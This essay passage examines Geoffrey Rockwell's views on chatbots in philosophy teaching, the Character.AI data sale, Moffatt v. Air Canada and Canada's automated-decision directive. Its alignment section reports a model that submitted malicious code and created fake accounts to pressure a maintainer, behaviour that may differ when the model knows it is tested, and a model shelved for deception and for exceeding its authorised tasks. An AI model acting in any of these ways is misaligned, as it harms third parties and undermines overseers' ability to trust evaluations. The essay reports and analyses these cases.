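These numbers only include the cheating that the teachers noticed, and the argument is much weaker now that a model can easily play a doubtful undergraduate and an AI agent can do the copying. Rockwell's exercise is even easier to cheat on, since a student can get a whole dialogue with one request. It teaches more about dialogue as a form of writing, but a teacher would have to grade what the student said about the result, ideally in person.

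One reader of the post objected that ChatGPT was a bullshit generator and asked why students shouldn't talk to a classmate or the teacher instead. Smithson and Zweber had tried both, but dialogues between students tended to go wrong without an instructor, and oral exams took too much time for someone teaching three or four classes of over thirty students. They added that Socrates often argued with sophists, the paid teachers of persuasion whom Plato portrays as caring more about winning than about truth. ChatGPT's errors could also help the teachers judge what students understood. When it gave a caricature of what Descartes meant by "clear and distinct perception", they could see who understood Descartes by who corrected it.

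That is a good reply, but it depends on the chatbot making mistakes a beginner can catch. As models improve, their remaining errors will probably be harder to spot, and students will have less to correct.

In University Affairs' *Let's keep the "human" in the humanities*, a teacher in Carleton University's humanities programme also starts from Socrates but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The essay calls chatbots "synthetic sophists", whose persuasive answers can prove weak on closer inspection, and points out that Socrates talked to real people. It asks only for "at least some machine-free learning spaces", which Rockwell's proposal doesn't rule out, and accepts that technology can help with learning and research.

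The deeper disagreement is about whether it matters that a chatbot has nothing at stake in a conversation. In *AI Can Teach Our Students the Art of Dialogue*, Weinberger sees this as an advantage, because students may criticise a chatbot more fearlessly than they would a person. But he also wants them to discuss one another's transcripts in class, because conversation between people builds bonds that a chatbot can't replace. This seems the most sensible arrangement, since a student can practise an objection on a chatbot and then try it on a classmate who actually holds the view it challenges and may be hurt or persuaded.

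### What students remember afterwards

A professor near retirement, writing below the Carleton essay, repeated a younger colleague's remark that AI "atrophies the skills you need to use AI intelligently". Several recent experiments relevant to this worry have had mixed results.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to study with or without AI. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen, while the other could use only traditional resources. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

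The group with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, against an average of 50 percent. Graders also rated the AI group's unaided second essays higher, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gains are modest (7.2 points on a five-question test is about a third of a question), but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that using a chatbot simply stops people learning.

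How students used the AI seems to have mattered. Most users asked it to explain things and kept their gains, while gains faded for the roughly 9 percent who mainly had it write for them. That group was probably fewer than ten people, and they chose to work that way, so they may have already differed from the others. Still, the pattern suggests caution about Rockwell's proposal that students edit chatbot output into a coherent whole, since editing can involve a great deal of thinking or almost none.

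A longer trial in a course on mathematical proof was less encouraging. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) compared 75 students who had early access to AI help with 78 who got it later. Homework done with AI help improved, but on the next exam, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the later group 71.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

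Chatbots do better when they are used only for tutoring. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) at the company Handshake AI gave 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Participants took tests modelled on the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, before and after the hour. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 points more than the videos did, and came within 0.6 points of human tutoring. AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent in the quantitative half, but the study could not establish equivalence in the verbal half, which is closer to what a philosophy teacher does.

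None of these experiments measured whether students became better at arguing, the purpose of the dialogue assignments. A fair test would have some students debate a chatbot for a term while others debate classmates or write papers, then have all of them argue with a stranger.

### The sale of Character.AI

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, the company behind Rockwell's professor, in 2021. Lawyers suing the company say the engineers developed its underlying technology while working on LaMDA, the model Blake Lemoine came to believe was sentient. Families sued Character.AI and Google over children who had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. The first case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had sexualised conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character before his death. In October 2025 Character.AI said it would ban open-ended chats for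 users under 18. In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle, and the filings contained no admission of liability, as Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included its users' conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected in late November. The sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had confided in "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm or eating disorders.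 Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell it.

The auction went ahead, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winner as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million for the platform. According to the attorneys general, that firm was set up only on November 13. Character.AI says the buyer will keep the service running and receive its accounts, characters and chats, but no data from under-18s' accounts, which addresses one of the main objections. The company makes a general promise of high privacy standards for adults but doesn't say what the buyer may do with their old chats. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

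An ethics exercise is awkward to run on such a service. A student who questions the professor about euthanasia may well mention a dying grandparent, and the ELIZA effect makes it easy to say more than intended. In his essay, Rockwell warns students about believing what a chatbot tells them, but not about disclosing personal information to it. His Gamergate team had thought hard about which students its work might expose, and a teacher could do the same before setting an assignment. The attorneys general could not do this for Rockwell's students, since they act for residents of their own states and he teaches in Alberta.

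The professor character may also change or disappear. A new owner can replace the model or close the service, and a teacher who planned a course around the character would have to start again. The ban on open-ended chats already excludes first-year students who are still 17.

The exercise doesn't need Character.AI. A commenter on Smithson and Zweber's post, who was worried about how companies use what people type, pointed to models that run on a local computer and to a service for German academics. A university could offer something similar, let students save their own transcripts, and delete the rest at the end of term. Teachers could also supply invented cases so that nobody has to draw on their own family. Smithson and Zweber's check against cheating relies on a link that OpenAI provides, but the university could instead keep its own log until it has marked the work.

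## Who answers for an AI system, and which risks come first

A chatbot's mistake can also cost its user money. Rockwell opens the abstract of a talk on Responsible AI with the case of Jake Moffatt, who relied on an Air Canada chatbot's advice about fares after a death in the family, and asks who was responsible for the chatbot. Responsible AI is an approach to AI ethics concerned with who must answer for a system and by what procedures. According to the abstract, the talk will cover how governments such as Canada's put the approach into practice, then philosophers' work on moral responsibility, and end with conclusions for digital humanists, which the abstract doesn't state.

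Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked, applied within a week and spent months asking for a refund of the fare difference. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

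The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved each point. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was on another page of its website, but did not explain why customers should have to check one page against another.

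Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, a chatbot is just part of a company's website.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. By the decision's own figures, the damages are $20 too low. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36. He made another $10 error in adding up what the outbound flight should have cost. Anyone can find these errors because he showed his working and signed it, which is much of what Responsible AI demands of automated decisions.

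### Cause, liability and blame

The answer to Rockwell's question depends on whether it is about what caused the loss, who has to pay for it, or who deserves blame.

The chatbot's answer was a cause of Moffatt's loss. Whoever set up the chatbot presumably contributed too, as did whoever failed to check its answers against the airline's policy. Moffatt could also have followed the link. A list of causes like this can be long and still not settle who should pay.

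Rivers only had to decide which party should pay, and could do so without knowing how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never explained. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. Moffatt consulted it before ChatGPT came out, so an employee may well have written the answer word for word. This makes the case a slightly awkward example for AI ethics, because staff can read all of a scripted chatbot's answers in advance, but nobody can do that with a language model, which composes new ones.

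In the Air Canada decision, Rivers writes that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, as if the care it took made no difference. But a company is negligent only if it fails to take reasonable care. An airline that had tested a language model on thousands of questions might meet that standard and still mislead a passenger, who would then bear the loss. The decision doesn't settle such a case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to an academic mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

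Blame usually depends on what someone knew and could have done differently. Whoever was behind the chatbot's wrong answer may have made an honest mistake. The airline's worst conduct probably came later, when it knew that its chatbot had misled a bereaved customer and still refused to refund a few hundred dollars. As far as the ruling shows, people chose to refuse the refund, and asking who was responsible for the chatbot can distract from that choice.

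### How Canada scores its own systems

Responsible AI tries to settle who will answer for a system before it harms anyone. The Canadian government does this mainly through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019 and binds most federal departments. It makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, responsible for meeting its requirements. The 2023 version required that official to have the system tested for bias, give people a way to challenge its decisions and, for all but the lowest-impact systems, tell people in advance that a machine was involved. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and *SCITUS* (2026) gives June 24, 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

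A department starts with a questionnaire, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 questions about precautions are worth up to 75. Questions about data account for 55 of the risk points, more than any other area, which fits Rockwell's view that an ethics of AI should look at data. The risk score, as a percentage, determines the system's level, from I to IV. The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

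A system that scores 90 risk points, or about 53 percent, is at Level III. If the department's precautions earn at least 60 of their 75 points, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. The score falls to about 45 percent and the system drops to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. It is odd that good privacy plans and thorough consultation can remove the requirement for a person who might have caught the system's mistakes, though these precautions probably do make the system safer.

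Odder still, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. That is cautious for questions about precautions, but for questions about risk, the department's ignorance makes its system look safer.

Departments also score themselves. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a consultancy that helps governments with these assessments, lists self-scoring and the lack of independent enforcement among the directive's weaknesses. But departments must publish their results, so outsiders can at least check them for errors, as they can with Rivers's arithmetic.

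The directive wouldn't have helped Moffatt. It doesn't bind private companies, and within government it covers only decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system that scores a client, even if an officer makes the final decision, but not a chatbot that directs people to government websites. A federal chatbot that got a refund rule wrong would probably fall outside the directive too, because stating a rule doesn't decide anyone's case.

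### Uses that people can't see

In his December 2023 interview with Amii, Rockwell was concerned about the biases that language models pick up from their training data, especially when organisations deploy the models without being open about it. He said he was particularly worried about models that people never get to talk to, used "out of sight" by a government office, for example, or by a bank working out someone's credit score.

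This worry is still justified. Moffatt won partly because of a saved screenshot of the chatbot's words. If a bank turns someone down because of a hidden score, that person has no similar evidence to save. Secrecy also keeps researchers from getting the data they need to show discrimination.

Before the Canadian government set up a public register of its uses of AI, Treasury Board official Kara Beckles said there was no "full and complete list" of them, Global News reported. When the register opened in November 2025, it covered more than 400 systems in 42 institutions, according to *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

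That is progress, but large gaps remain. The directive does not apply to national security systems, banks, or the Canada Revenue Agency, which Button describes as one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have set out broad principles for developing AI, but it died in January 2025 when the prime minister prorogued Parliament.

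### How far off was general AI?

Rockwell also told Amii that he disagreed with people who saw large language models as a sign that artificial general intelligence was very close, with superintelligence to follow. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. He did not think the ethical problem of the moment was aligning superintelligence, meaning making it pursue what its developers and users intend.

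His view of the timing looks worse now than it did in 2023. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved, with the help of AI, the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *The human voice* (Sloan, 2026) praised how human Alpöge's announcement was. Rockwell gave no date, so no single result refutes him, and a system can be superb at mathematics and still poor at other things. But the people he disagreed with expected language models to lead quickly to much more capable AI, and they were closer to the truth than he was.

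He gave no argument for his view in the edited interview, though he may have meant his remark that a model only predicts words as part of one.

### Alignment failures in existing models

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users would not have encountered it in this configuration. Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

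When the institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So even if Rockwell had got his ethics professor on Character.AI to admit that deceiving people is wrong, that would have been poor evidence of how the model would act.

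It is hard to say who would have answered for any harm. Rivers based Air Canada's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, but the maintainer was not a customer of the institute or of Anthropic. Canada's directive exempts systems in test environments, on the reasonable assumption that a test won't affect real clients. Canadian rules don't apply to a British institute, but its test reached a real person, and a Canadian department's test of an AI agent with internet access could too.

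Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is reassuring that OpenAI stopped a release because of its own tests, though it also set the standards and decided whether the model met them.

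Rockwell's claim was about superintelligence, and neither of these models is superintelligent, so he could still defend it as worded. But it no longer seems right to treat present harms and alignment as competing priorities. If a benefits office used a model that deceived its users and went beyond its authorised tasks, the model would cause the kind of hidden harm that worried him.

Alignment failures also weaken the procedures that Responsible AI relies on. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the British institute's replays, but their output more often stated that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests. A department could test such a model before launch, get clean results, and still see unexpected behaviour afterwards. This is a good argument for continuous monitoring, which AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*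 (2025) recommends alongside safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power.

### Persuasion by conversation

Rockwell's other worry in 2023 was targeted persuasion. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had tried to use people's personal data to aim advertisements at them individually. He thought someone could now do the same with dialogue, which would be more convincing than an advertisement.

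Rockwell was right about how persuasive dialogue with an AI can be. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These comparisons don't measure how much tailoring a message to someone's personal data adds, so they support his worry about conversation more than his worry about targeting.

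Hidden persuasion has so far proved much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The topic may not come up often in ordinary use, so the covert group may have heard fewer arguments. A 1-point shift could still decide a close election if a popular chatbot did this to everyone.

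The larger shift, 21 points, is more troubling for Rockwell's remedies because he wanted transparency, and the chatbot that produced it was open about what it was doing. Labelling persuasive chatbots is still worthwhile, but it may not protect people much.

### Which risks should come first?

The best case for Rockwell's priorities is that they don't depend on a forecast. Telling loan applicants that a machine scored them is worth doing whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty, and governments already know roughly how to do it. Speculation about extinction can also draw attention away from this work. When Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a statement treating AI as a possible extinction risk, some Canadian AI leaders found the idea outlandish and said that such fears only got in the way of the oversight AI needed, according to The Logic's *Is artificial intelligence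 a threat to humanity?*

The best argument against him is that people may need to start early on a distant risk if preparing for it takes years and nobody can undo the damage. Air Canada could repay Moffatt, but people who lost control of a system far more capable than they are might have no chance to correct the mistake. Canada's own directive supports this reasoning, because it associates its highest level with effects that are "irreversible and perpetual". By that standard, the misalignment of very capable systems should be near the top of a list of risks, even if its worst effects are still some way off.

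The case against treating alignment as a problem for later is stronger now than it was in 2023, when Rockwell could reasonably do so. Less than three years afterwards, a model attacked a real software project. Hidden scoring by governments and banks still deserves the attention he wanted for it, but he gave no good reason to put alignment behind it. Many of the same measures, such as keeping logs and letting outsiders test systems, would help with both.

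### The research council

Rockwell now helps advise a programme that covers both kinds of risk. The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and CIFAR runs one of its research programmes. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025), published on February 3, 2025, named Rockwell as one of the first nine members of the programme's research council, not counting its co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis. The council advises CIFAR on how to run the programme. Most of the other members are computer scientists or officials of research institutes, while Rockwell is a philosopher who studies video games and old texts.

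The programme had $27 million, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). Its grants were typically $100,000 for up to a year, and up to $700,000 for networks of researchers working on problems that take longer. The institute has no regulatory authority, so it can't make a bank disclose how it scores its customers or stop a company from releasing a model.

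The programme's first priorities were close to Rockwell's. Its co-directors said it would begin with current and emerging risks and leave the threat from superintelligence for later. But CIFAR also asks it to address "both short- and long-term risks" of the most advanced systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, also combines the two, putting methods for assessing AI's effects on society in the same chapter as methods for assessing the risk of losing control of it.

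Rockwell does not appear to have publicly revised what he said about superintelligence, and joining the council isn't evidence that he changed his mind. At a 2025 conference session with Philip McRae of the Alberta Teachers' Association, he discussed mass job losses and the "cognitive atrophy" of skills such as critical thinking. Amii's *Geoffrey Rockwell, Empowering Minds, Upper Bound 2025* (2025) reports that the two speakers wanted everyone to be able to question and test AI tools and "align" them with their deepest values. The word "align" suggests some common ground with alignment researchers, but the speakers wanted the public to do this work. A teacher or a loan applicant can question a chatbot's answers but cannot find out whether the model behaves differently when it is tested.
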